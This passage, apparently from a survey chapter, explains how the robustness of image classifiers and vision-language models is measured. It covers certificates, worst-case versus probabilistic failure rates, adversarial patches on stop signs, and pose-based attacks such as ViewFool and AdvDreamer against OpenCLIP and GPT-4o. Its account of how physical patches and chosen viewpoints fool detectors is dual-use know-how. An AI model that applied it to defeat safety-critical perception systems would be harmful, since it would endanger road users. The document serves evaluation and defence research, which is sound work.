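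Smoothing works on networks far too large for interval splitting because it needs only their outputs. It still takes a lot of computation, with each certificate requiring tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). The certificates are also statistical. Each of Fischer and colleagues' certificates holds with 99 per cent confidence, so up to about ten in every thousand could be wrong.

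### Certificates for a moving camera

Rotating a picture about its centre is like tilting the camera sideways. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended interval bounds to a camera that turns or moves in any direction in front of a flat surface, such as a road sign. They tested networks from a verification competition on 100 pictures per dataset. For an MNIST network, the share of digits they could certify fell quickly as they widened the range of angles through which the camera could turn to one side.

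| Camera turns by up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

This seems to conflict with Cohen and colleagues certifying a network on every correctly classified digit up to 30°. However, that network's training included rotated digits, and the angles measure different things. Turning a camera sideways shifts the whole picture across the frame. Durand and colleagues' formulas suggest a focal length of about one and a half picture widths, so a 5° turn would move the digit by about 13 per cent of the picture's width and a 10° turn by about 27 per cent. Wider ranges also loosen the pixel bounds, so the network may still classify some digits correctly throughout the 10° range. Durand and colleagues name further splitting as the usual remedy for loose bounds.

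The direction of movement matters as much as its size. Over a range from 0° to 5°, the researchers certified 61 per cent of MNIST digits when the camera tilted sideways, 25 per cent when it turned to one side and only 5 per cent when it pitched up or down. For a network that classifies German road signs, they certified nothing under any of six kinds of movement, although 178 of the checks ran out of time. For a runway-detection network for pilots, which its developers had not trained for robustness, they certified 16 per cent of the pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1°.

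### Search and proof together

While a search gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, certificates give an upper bound, because a certified picture can't fail within the range. So

share found to fail ≤ W ≤ 1 − share certified.

If a grid search finds failures on 40 per cent of pictures and proofs certify another 45 per cent, the worst-case failure rate is between 40 and 55 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent are undecided. A longer search might find failures on some of them, and a tighter proof might certify others.

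Balunović and colleagues published both parts of this calculation for small networks, with about 10,000 neurons for MNIST and 45,000 for CIFAR-10. Their search tried 100 random settings per picture. The percentages exclude pictures that the network misclassified from the start.

| Dataset | Range | Found to fail | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
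| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.2% |
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 0% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| MNIST | Rotation ±5°, size ±5%, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |

For CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 10°, the bracket is tight, from 10.8 to 12.2 per cent. When the MNIST test combines four variables, the bracket runs from 0 to 66 per cent and is nearly useless, even though each variable has a small range. Each row uses a separately trained network, so this one may be less robust to the combination, but the search found no failures, which makes a looser proof the more likely cause. Each extra variable multiplies the number of cases to check, as in grid search, so a tester with limited time has to use wider intervals and accept looser bounds.

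Cohen and colleagues' rerun shows that a better proof can remove the uncertainty in a worst-case failure rate. For rotations of up to 30°, the rate was between 2 and 14 per cent with 6° intervals, and exactly 2 per cent with 1° intervals. These rates count all 100 digits, including the two misclassified from the start. The two papers' different ways of counting also explain why Cohen and colleagues report 65 per cent certified for the CIFAR-10 rotation test, while Balunović and colleagues report 87.8 per cent. Both percentages represent 65 pictures, out of 100 for Cohen and colleagues and out of 74 for Balunović and colleagues.

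The two bounds bracket the failure rate only if they apply to the same system, inputs and range. In Fischer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, they apply to different systems. A worst-of-100 search over rotations of up to 30° reduced a standard network's accuracy from 91 to 26 per cent, a failure rate of at least 74 per cent. The certificates for the same dataset and range cover 25 per cent of pictures, which gives a failure rate of at most 75 per cent, but they apply to a vote over rotated and noisy copies, using another network with different training. Either system's true failure rate could therefore lie outside the range of 74 to 75 per cent. *Position* (2025) also stresses that smoothing certifies the new classifier it builds.

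Voting can change the failure rate a lot. Fischer and colleagues also tested a simpler vote, without the noise, on the rotated pictures that had reduced the standard network's accuracy to 26 per cent, and the vote got 85 per cent right. The search had picked the angles that were hardest for the standard network, so this isn't a worst-case result for the vote. A lower bound for the voting classifier would require a new search against the vote itself.

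The ranges used in the search and the proof must match in detail too. Durand and colleagues' certificates for 0° to 5° do not limit the number of failures at −3°. The search and the proof must also fill empty edges in the same way. For a camera turning by up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures when they filled the gap with black and 42 per cent when they filled it by repeating the picture's edge.

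## What each measure reports about the same test

An EOT success rate and a worst-case search can give very different figures for the same system over the same range, because they assume different things about what the attacker can choose. Suppose an attacker has a set of patches and one stop sign to put them on, and a tester has fixed the range of views and the sampling distribution. There are at least four sensible ways to score the attack:

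- The all-views rate is 100 per cent if a single patch succeeds in every view, and 0 otherwise.
- The fixed-patch average is the success rate of the best single patch over views drawn from the sampling distribution. EOT is a method for finding a patch that comes close to it.
- The changing-patch average is the share of views in which at least one patch succeeds, as if the attacker could swap patches whenever the view changed.
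- The any-view rate is 100 per cent if at least one patch succeeds in at least one view, and 0 otherwise.

A "view" here can be any setting of the nuisance variables, and a "patch" can be any perturbation. If the test uses many signs, the tester averages each score across them.

Each score is at most as high as the next one in the list. Let F(d, t) = 1 when patch d succeeds in view t, and let E be the average over views. Then

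max_d min_t F(d, t) ≤ max_d E[F(d, t)] ≤ E[max_d F(d, t)] ≤ max_d max_t F(d, t).

The proof has three steps:

1. For any patch, the lowest value of F over the views can't exceed the average value. This is true of every patch, so the all-views rate can't exceed the fixed-patch average.
2. In any view, no patch does better than the best patch for that view. Averaging over the views shows that an attacker with one fixed patch can't beat an attacker who swaps.
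3. An average can't exceed the highest value that goes into it, so the changing-patch average can't exceed the any-view rate.

### Two patches and five views

Suppose there are five equally likely views. Patch A succeeds in views 1, 2 and 3, patch B succeeds in views 3 and 4, and neither succeeds in view 5. The all-views rate is 0 because neither patch succeeds in all five views. Patch A is the better single patch, succeeding in three of the five. Together, the patches succeed in four views. The any-view rate is 100 per cent because it requires success in only one view. The table also gives the scores for two narrower ranges and for a wider one, which adds five views in which neither patch works.

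| Range | All-views rate | Fixed-patch average | Changing-patch average | Any-view rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Views 1 to 4 | 0% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Views 1 to 5 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Views 1 to 10 | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Every row uses the same patches and detector. Widening the range can lower the all-views rate but not raise it, because each patch has to work in more views. The any-view rate, like any worst-case failure rate, can't fall, and the two averages can move either way.

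Several experiments described earlier measured something close to one of these scores. Athalye and colleagues' turtle kept one texture throughout, so its success rate is a fixed-patch average. Biton and colleagues adapted their projected patches to each distance, angle and light level, which is the condition the changing-patch average measures. Răduţoiu and colleagues counted a success only if all three of their cameras reported the target label, which makes theirs an all-views test with three views.

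A real test usually understates all four scores because nobody can try every possible patch. A tester who had only patch B would report an average of 40 per cent over the five views and might never learn that 60 per cent was possible.

The scores are also based on the assumption that the detector never misses the bare sign. If it sometimes does, the tester should report the attack gain instead of the raw averages.

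### Choosing a number

A company that wants to buy the detector for a fleet of cars mostly needs to know how many failures to expect. If a vandal sticks patch A on a sign and leaves it there, the company can use the fixed-patch average to estimate this, provided that the test samples views in the same proportions as the cars encounter them on their routes. With 1,000 cars that each classify the sign once, the company should expect 600 failures if the five views are equally common on its roads, and 300 if all ten are. The company needs data on its routes to choose between these figures.

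A regulator deciding whether to approve the detector has more reason to look at the any-view rate. If a certificate supports it, a low rate over many signs means that few are vulnerable anywhere in the range. A high rate is much less informative, because it doesn't distinguish a detector that fails in one view from one that fails in all. The regulator would then need the averages too, especially the changing-patch average if attackers are likely to use projectors or screens.

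An attacker who can use only one patch and has no control over the traffic would choose patch A for its 60 per cent success rate. But an attacker can often choose which sign to attack. If drivers on a narrow lane see the sign only from views 1 to 3, patch A works on every driver there, so the first row of the table applies to an attacker who chooses that lane, rather than the third.

The relevant measure also depends on how the car combines its readings. Suppose a car passes through all five views on each approach. If one correct reading is enough to make it stop, an attacker needs a patch that succeeds in every view, so neither patch can make the car drive through. If the car follows the majority of its readings, patch A succeeds because it fools the car in three of the five views. If a single false reading of "speed limit 80" makes the car accelerate, the any-view rate is the one that matters.

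### Two meanings of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" can refer to the worst condition for the system or for the attacker. In the five-view example, view 3 is as bad as possible for the detector because both patches work there, while view 5 is as bad as possible for the attacker. A detector is robust in the worst case if its any-view rate is 0, and a patch is robust in the worst case if it succeeds in every view. Neither the detector nor the patches meet these criteria in the example, so one paper could report a failure of worst-case robustness because the detector failed, and another could report the same thing because the patches failed.

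In EOT, the attacker searches for the patch that is worst for the system on average across randomly sampled views. A low EOT success rate therefore doesn't rule out a patch that always works from one particular position.

Some researchers average over the perturbation as well, instead of searching for the worst one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, add random noise to a picture and measure how often the classifier keeps its original answer. They compare a picture on which the classifier keeps its answer for 99 per cent of the noise samples with one on which it does so for only 1 per cent. A worst-case test scores both pictures as not robust, since the classifier fails on at least one nearby version of each.

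### Tolerating a share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, define probabilistic robustness with a tolerance ρ. An input counts as a failure only if the system fails on it in more than that share of conditions. In the notation used earlier, the failure rate is

P_ρ(d) = Pr[ share of conditions t with F(d, t) = 1 is greater than ρ ], with x drawn from the test inputs,

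where the sampling distribution determines the share. With ρ = 0 this is the worst-case failure rate, ignoring failures at isolated points.

P_ρ, the share of signs that fail in more than the tolerated fraction of views, can differ greatly from the average failure rate. Suppose the average is 2 per cent and the tolerance is 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of signs fail in every view and the others never fail, P_ρ is 2 per cent. If every sign fails in 2 per cent of views, P_ρ is 100 per cent, and raising the tolerance to 5 per cent lowers it to 0.

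Robey and colleagues defined the measure for noise added to pixels. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) extended it to any set of transformations, which can include changes of angle or light. They contrast an adversary who searches the whole range for a failure with a "lazy adversary" who draws one transformation at random.

The choice of range is especially important when there is a tolerance, because a small change in the range can switch an input from fail to pass. With a tolerance of 35 per cent, a sign with patch A on it fails over the five views, where the patch succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but passes over the ten views, where the patch succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If a patch works in h equally likely views and the tolerance is ρ, the sign passes once the range contains at least h/ρ views. For patch A and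 a tolerance of 35 per cent, nine views are enough. Even with a tolerance of 1 per cent, the sign passes if the tester includes 300 views and the patch works in only three.

### Random noise and optimised noise

Robey and colleagues tested their measure on pixel noise, with no patch and no change of view. The noise is the nuisance variable, and its range is defined by the most that any pixel value may change. For CIFAR-10 pictures, they set this limit at 8/255 (about 0.03) on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and sampled the noise uniformly within it. They also ran PGD (projected gradient descent), an optimised attack that works much like Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative attack.

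The paper compared networks trained in several ways. Its own method draws random noise for each training picture and concentrates on the draws with the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy of three networks. The fourth column shows the share of pictures that each network gets right under at least 99 per cent of the noise, which is a tolerance of 1 per cent.

| Training | No noise | Random noise | Tolerance of 1% | PGD attack |
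|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Against PGD attacks | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The network that does best with the 1 per cent tolerance does worst under attack. (The paper puts its lead at that tolerance at more than six points over every other method, but the best of the others scored 82.9, so the lead is nearer 5.7.)

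Noise and attack differ so much because even a small CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 values, three for each pixel. An attacker allowed to move the picture a fixed total distance across these values can move it entirely in the direction that hurts the classifier most. Random noise of the same total size spreads across 3,072 directions and typically moves the picture only about 1/√3072, or a fifty-fifth, as far in the harmful one. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified problem with two bell-shaped classes. As the number of values grows, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness shrinks towards zero for any tolerance above 0, but not for a tolerance of exactly 0.

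This reasoning doesn't carry over well to viewing conditions. Angle, distance and brightness are only a few variables, and a random draw can easily produce a combination that causes an error. The standard CIFAR-10 network in Engstrom and colleagues' tests got 39 per cent of pictures wrong after a single random rotation and shift. Failures that are extremely rare among noise patterns may be common among poses, so a high probabilistic robustness score for noise is little evidence of robustness to a change of view.

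### PRBench

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark dedicated to probabilistic robustness. It covers 229 trained models, ten network designs and seven datasets. For most datasets the noise limits are about 0.03, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and the tolerances are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The testers draw 100 noise samples for each picture.

The table shows some results for ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, on CIFAR-10. The middle columns give average accuracy under uniformly random noise, counting only pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last column gives accuracy over all pictures under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong optimised attacks.

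| Training | No noise | Limit 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 61.7% | 47.1% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 70.5% | About 0% |
| Against PGD attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Quadrupling the noise limit cuts the standard network's score from 97.6 to 47.1 per cent, while the network trained against PGD attacks loses less than 5 points. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors conclude that training against optimised attacks usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it, and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods.

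At the narrow end of the range, this conclusion depends on leaving out the pictures that a network gets wrong from the start. A network trained against PGD attacks gets about one picture in six wrong from the start. If those pictures count as failures, the scores at a limit of 0.03 are about 93 per cent for standard training, 93 for training on noise and 84 for training against PGD attacks. At 0.08, training on noise still leads training against PGD attacks, 86 to 82. Training against PGD attacks moves ahead at 0.10, and at 0.12 it leads 80 to 66.

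*PRBench* treats the inclusion of wrongly classified pictures in Robey and colleagues' code as an inconsistency and excludes them. In support, it quotes the view that such a picture should have a robustness of 0. But scoring a picture 0 keeps it in the count, which is what Robey and colleagues did. Excluding these pictures is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of noise. But buyers such as hospitals and carmakers have to deal with every wrong answer, so the count over all pictures seems more useful to them.

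The benchmark also compares Robey and colleagues' method with simple training on random noise. At a noise limit of 0.03 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, noise training scored 94.9 per cent and their method scored 92.6 per cent. Noise training took 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 61 for their method. The comparison excludes pictures that were initially misclassified. Including them would widen the gap, because the network trained on noise also initially classified more pictures correctly.

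The score can depend on the distribution of the noise as well as its limit. At a limit of 0.12, the standard network scored 47.1 per cent with uniform noise, 30.6 per cent with noise from a bell curve and 29.8 per cent with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Reporting only the limit would leave this 17-point difference unexplained. For the network trained against PGD attacks, the three scores were within 4 points of one another.

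A hundred samples per picture are plenty for an average over thousands of pictures, but too few to decide whether one picture meets a tolerance of 1 per cent. A picture passes if it fails on at most one of the 100 draws. A picture with a true failure rate of 2 per cent, twice the tolerance, will still pass about 40 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues found that for simple MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, a stable estimate took around 10,000 draws per picture. They developed faster formulas that approximate the classifier's decision boundaries near each picture as flat.

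### Training for the average, tested on two ranges

In September 2026, a year after PRBench, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) proposed a compromise between training on random noise and training on optimised attacks. The method, PAT, starts from a random picture and repeatedly nudges it closer to the training picture and towards a wrong answer, adding a little random noise at each step. The network then trains on the results, with slightly less weight on the examples that fool it most, to keep rare, extreme examples from dominating the training.

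The researchers again tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 100 noise samples per picture.

| Training | No noise | Noise scale 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | PGD attack, limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 49.8% | 36.6% | 24.2% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Against PGD attacks | 82.0% | 95.3% | 92.6% | 87.7% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 95.5% | 93.4% | 89.3% | 80.6% | 32.5% |

Under random noise, PAT's advantage over the older method of training against PGD attacks depends on the noise range. PAT leads by 0.3 points at a scale of 0.10, which is practically a tie, and by 3.6 points at 0.20. Under the PGD attack, it trails by 13.3 points.

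The noise columns also use scales about three to six times the limit in the attack column, so the 80.6 and 32.5 per cent don't compare the network's accuracy under random and optimised changes of the same size. If the researchers had let the attack change pixels by up to 0.20, accuracy under attack could only have been lower, so the true gap between average and worst case is wider than the table shows.

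*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* presents the weaker result under attack as a consequence of the theory, since PAT deliberately gives less weight to extreme cases. The ablation tests, which remove one part of the method at a time, only partly support this explanation. Without the reduced weights, the same network scored 79.8 per cent at a noise scale of 0.20, so the weights account for less than 1 point of the 3.6-point lead. Removing them left accuracy under the PGD attack no better, at 32.2 per cent. Most of the gain, and nearly all of the loss, seems to come from the way PAT generates its examples. The weights helped more with a larger network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where they raised the score at the same noise scale from 64.0 to 67.1 per cent.

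### The argument over tolerance

The main argument for a tolerance is that rare conditions dominate worst-case measures. A sign with one bad angle in a thousand gets the same worst-case score as a sign with a thousand bad angles, and a developer who trains against that one angle may make the system worse everywhere else. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, training against the worst noise lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 10 points. Robey and colleagues compare their approach to a long-standing practice in control engineering, where designers often require a system to work with high probability because designing for every possible disturbance would be too restrictive.

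A tolerance also helps identify which conditions cause trouble. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested a network that sorts microscope pictures of bowel tissue into nine classes. Its accuracy was 90.7 per cent on clean pictures. Under random changes, its average score was 66.0 per cent for poor focus, 40.2 per cent for motion blur, and 62.8 and 76.8 per cent for the two directions of brightness change. A laboratory could reasonably respond by steadying its microscope, whereas worst-case scores close to zero for every condition would not show which problem to fix first. However, the paper doesn't give the range of each change, so motion blur may have scored lowest only because the researchers blurred the pictures more heavily than they changed anything else.

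Robey and colleagues show that for some families of classifiers, a developer needs far fewer training examples to learn a classifier that meets a tolerance than one that meets a worst-case requirement. Raman and colleagues prove that this isn't true in general. For any fixed tolerance, they construct a very simple family of classifiers for which no amount of training data guarantees that a learner that must choose from that family will come close to its best member. The sharp cut-off between pass and fail, which was also awkward in the patch example, causes this problem, and scores that change gradually with the share of failures avoid it.

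The strongest objection to a tolerance is that an attacker can cause conditions that would otherwise be rare. The network trained by Robey and colleagues' method met the 1 per cent tolerance on 88.6 per cent of pictures, but an attacker who could choose the noise defeated it on 99.3 per cent of them. Han and colleagues describe worst-case robustness as motivated by security, and average-case robustness as better suited to understanding and debugging a model.

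Another objection is that the sampling distribution may be wrong. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work on probabilistic robustness assumes a known distribution, usually an even spread or a bell curve, and that testers can rarely justify this assumption for a real application. They propose specifying a set of plausible distributions and reporting the lowest robustness that any of them gives. They prove that the resulting failure rate is at least as high as the rate for any single distribution in the set, and no higher than the worst-case rate. If the set includes every distribution within the range, the resulting rate equals the worst-case rate, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst condition.

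Patch A succeeds 60 per cent of the time over five equally likely views. If the tester knows only that no view makes up more than 25 per cent, the highest possible success rate is 75 per cent, reached when views 1, 2 and 3 are each at the limit. The figure is still 75 per cent over the ten views, so adding views where the patch fails no longer improves the system's result. But someone has to choose the limit, and raising it to a third would increase the figure to 100 per cent.

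In practice, Wang and colleagues search only mixtures of bell curves, adjusting the mixture to make the classifier fail as often as possible. They acknowledge that the worst distribution in the full set may not be such a mixture. The failure rate they find is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case rate they define.

For a physical attack, the tester can combine the measures by taking the worst case over the patch and the sign, which the attacker chooses, and averaging over the weather, which nobody controls. Suppose that patch A works only in dry weather, which occurs on 70 per cent of days. Its success rate averaged over the five views and the weather is 42 per cent. If the attacker puts it on the narrow lane, where drivers see only views 1 to 3, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The any-view rate is 100 per cent because it assumes that the attacker can also choose the weather. In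 this test, it would be easy to defend tolerating failures that occur only in rare storms, but not those that occur only at rare viewing angles, because the attacker can choose a sign that drivers see from those angles.

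## Which ranges count as realistic

A tester can make almost any vision system fail by widening the range of lighting, pose or background far enough, so a high failure rate is evidence against the system only if the range is fair. There are three common standards for choosing a range. The loosest allows every physically possible condition. A stricter one allows only conditions in which people still recognise the object. The third allows only conditions that occur where the system will operate.

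An overturned school bus is physically possible and easy to recognise. Whether it counts as something that occurs in use depends on how rare an event must be before the tester ignores it. Most drivers never see one, but if a million cars each pass 1,000 vehicles a day, and one vehicle in ten million is an overturned bus, the fleet encounters 100 a day.

Drivers on a main road constantly pass stop signs that they see almost edge-on, because the signs at side roads face the side road. From 85° to the side, a 60-centimetre sign looks about 5 centimetres wide, and people would struggle to identify it from a single picture. A detector that misses these signs does no harm, since the car on the main road isn't supposed to stop.

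Whether lighting a face from below is realistic depends on the system. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face must often work in a dark room by the light of its own screen, while a passport gate with fixed lamps may never be used in such lighting. It also depends on the task, because people can tell at once that a face lit from below is a face, but may find it harder to say whose it is.

Whether people can recognise the object matters far more in a worst-case test than in an average. If they can't recognise it in 2 per cent of the range, those conditions add at most 2 percentage points to the average failure rate. But a search that draws 100 conditions for each picture and keeps the one that is worst for the system has an 87 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. A tester who checked randomly drawn pictures would find 98 per cent of them recognisable, even if many of the reported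 failures came from pictures that nobody could label.

### Thirty objects in every pose

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test over a very wide range, in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception v3 recognised well. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest included a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. They rendered each object on plain grey so that the classifier couldn't guess the label from the background. They made 36 ordinary views of each object by turning it about its vertical axis at three distances, and the classifier was right on 83.2 per cent of these views.

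They then drew poses at random. Yaw, pitch and roll could each be any angle, depth varied over 28 units, and the object's centre could be anywhere in the frame. White light came from straight above at three levels of brightness. They tested a million poses at each level, for a total of three million pictures per object.

The paper's claim that networks misclassify 97 per cent of the pose space comes from the median object, which the classifier got right in 3.09 per cent of poses. Accuracy ranged from 0.29 per cent for a jeep to 49.88 per cent for the umbrella. The mean of the 30 published figures is 7.1 per cent, so the average failure rate over this range of poses is about 93 per cent.

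That figure depends on the sampling distribution as well as the range. When the three angles are drawn uniformly, a vehicle's nose points within 30° of straight up or down in a third of draws, although only 13 per cent of all possible orientations are that steep.

Distance may also contribute. Alcorn and colleagues matched a second set-up closely to the first. In the second, the camera was between 2 and 30 units from the object, while the ordinary views were all from 4 to 8. At 30 units an object covers about 7 per cent as much of the picture as at 8, and most of the correct answers came from objects near the camera. However, three footballs in the same random search failed in only 4 to 5 per cent of poses. A football looks much the same from every direction, so this suggests that distance and the grey background can't explain most of the other failures.

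The researchers tested how close failures are to successes by taking 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changing one variable at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians.

| Variable changed | Share of new values that failed | Smallest change that caused a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
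| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

A hundred values spread around a full circle are 3.6° apart on average, so a finer search would probably have found smaller rotations that cause failures. The starting poses were random too, and many were probably unusual already. The table therefore doesn't show that rotating an ordinary upright bus by 8° would cause a failure.

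The evidence on lighting is weak. Alcorn and colleagues conclude that the failures persist at all three levels of brightness, since accuracy for the median object differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between them. But accuracy was only around 3 per cent, so it could hardly fall further. The direction of the light also never changed, so the test doesn't cover cases such as a face lit from below.

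They also searched for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label, using the 50 most common wrong labels for each object. Random search succeeded in a median of 78 per cent of attempts. Gradient search, which estimated each slope by nudging one variable, succeeded in 92 per cent. Gradient search did better here than in Engstrom and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it started from the best of 300 random poses. A third method, which used a renderer that calculates the slopes directly, succeeded in only 32 per cent, but its set-up differed, so that figure is hard to compare with the others.

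The paper emphasises that the failures carry over to other networks. AlexNet, an older classifier, got 99.9 per cent of Inception v3's confident failures wrong. But AlexNet also got 99.67 per cent of all random poses wrong, so this is almost no evidence of whether the two networks share weaknesses. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector, is more informative, because it was right on 81.0 per cent of the poses that Inception v3 had classified correctly with high confidence but on 24.5 per cent of those that Inception v3 had misclassified.

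### The search for similar training pictures

Alcorn and colleagues suspected that the training images contain almost no buses on their roofs because photographers rarely take such pictures. To check, they randomly selected misclassified poses and compared each with all of the roughly 1,300 training pictures of the same kind of object. They used AlexNet to turn every picture into a list of numbers, then looked at the five training pictures with the closest lists and found none with a similar pose.

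This supports the researchers' suspicion, but the method is partly circular. AlexNet fails on nearly all of these poses, so the features it computes for one overturned bus may not resemble those it computes for another. When the researchers searched 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures from every class, the closest matches sometimes belonged to the class that Inception v3 had wrongly chosen. Having a person look through the 1,300 bus pictures would have provided better evidence.

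### From a failed pose to a verdict

The step from "the model fails at this pose" to "the model is not robust" needs several premises:

1. The classifier gives the wrong label to a picture of a bus in this pose.
2. The pose causes the error, rather than a flaw in the picture.
3. "School bus" is still the right label.
4. The pose belongs to the range that the system ought to handle.
5. A robust system fails in no more than a tolerated share of that range, and this one exceeds it.

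Together, these imply that the system isn't robust over that range. They imply nothing about a narrower one.

To check that the rendering wasn't to blame for the wrong labels in their experiment, Alcorn and colleagues made 56 pairs of photographs and matching renders, and Inception v3 gave both pictures the same label in 71 per cent of pairs. They also filmed a real phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles, and found frames that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. So real objects also cause such failures, but four objects are too few to show how often.

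The claim that the correct label still applies to the misclassified renders has less support. The paper describes many of them as recognisable to people, but doesn't report what fraction are. Some poses must make the object unrecognisable, such as when a vehicle is so close that one panel fills the frame.

Most of the dispute is over whether the system ought to handle unusual poses, such as an overturned bus, at all. One objection is that failures on these poses reveal a gap in the training data and have little to do with adversarial weakness. An adversarial perturbation changes the system's answer on a picture that closely resembles thousands of training pictures, whereas a picture of an overturned bus resembles none of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists staying within the training distribution as one of the conditions under which models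 generalise well. On this view, the failure was predictable, and the remedy is to add pictures of overturned buses to the training data.

Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with 1,300 strange poses of each of 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent for those objects, but only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent for seven new objects of the same kinds. The added pictures all had grey backgrounds, which may have given the network an easy shortcut, and the researchers think that training on many more objects might help. Still, the result suggests that teaching a network to handle strange poses would take a lot of added data.

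The usual reply to the objection is that accidents produce rare poses. Alcorn and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which Tesla's driver-assistance system failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. An error is just as dangerous to the people in the car whether it comes from missing data or a deeper weakness. An attacker can also produce rare poses, for example by laying a traffic cone on its side.

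This reply works for some of the poses. After a crash, a bus usually ends up on its wheels, on one side or on its roof, facing any direction. The random search included such poses, but most of the poses it drew would be possible only in mid-air. The accident argument therefore supports testing a few resting positions, any heading, and the distances at which a car could still brake. The failure rate over that range could be well above or below 93 per cent.

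### A region of bad viewpoints

A single failing pose is also hard to reproduce. Suppose a classifier fails on a chair from every angle between 60° and 80°, and also between 41.5° and 42.5°, where it is most confident in the wrong answer. A search for the worst angle would return 42°. A photographer who can place a camera only to within 5° would see the failure in about one attempt in ten when aiming for 42°, but every time when aiming for 70°.

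ViewFool, which Dong, Ruan and colleagues published in 2022, searches for a whole distribution of bad viewpoints. According to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), it first builds a 3D representation of an object from photographs taken from many sides, using a neural radiance field (a network that learns how the object looks from any direction). It then adjusts the distribution to raise the classifier's loss, with a term that rewards spread. In general form, it solves

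maximise over p: E[ L(v) ] + λH(p), with v drawn from p,

where L(v) is the loss from viewpoint v, H(p) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and λ sets the value of spread. A distribution squeezed into the band at 42° would have a high loss but very low entropy, so with a large enough λ the search prefers the region around 70°. EOT works the other way round, since there the attacker fixes the distribution of views and adjusts the perturbation.

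Averaging over a region also guards against rendering flaws, because a stray smudge that fools the classifier from one viewpoint is unlikely to fool it from all the nearby ones. However, the method doesn't find a varied set of bad viewpoints. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with a successor, GMVFool, which fits a mixture of bell curves so that one search can cover several separate regions.

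### Changed poses in vision-language models

Several of the same researchers have since applied the idea to vision-language models in *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Their method needs only one photograph of each object. It cuts the object out, estimates its 3D shape, changes its pose and blends it back into the scene. The search covers six variables (three rotations, two shifts and size), within limits meant to keep the object recognisable to people.

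One of the models was OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which classifies a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best. On 300 ImageNet pictures, its accuracy was 98.0 per cent before any change and 62.6 per cent with random poses. It was 54.0 per cent with poses drawn from the distribution that the search found, and 18.0 per cent with the single pose at the centre of that distribution.

The difference between the last two figures measures how hard these failures are to reproduce. Accuracy is 36 points higher at poses around the centre than at the centre itself. Ruan and colleagues got a similar result when they re-created the failures with 12 real objects. OpenCLIP was right on all 12 ordinary photographs and on none of the software's altered versions, but it was right on 51.3 per cent of 3,807 video frames of the real objects in the same poses. They attribute the difference between the software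 and camera results to changes in the data and in the camera's settings. Imprecise placement is another likely cause.

Random poses account for 35 of the 80 points that OpenCLIP lost, and for a larger share of GPT-4o's loss. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 75.4 to 56.3 per cent with random poses. The search, which the researchers had run against a different model, lowered it only to 50.3 per cent.

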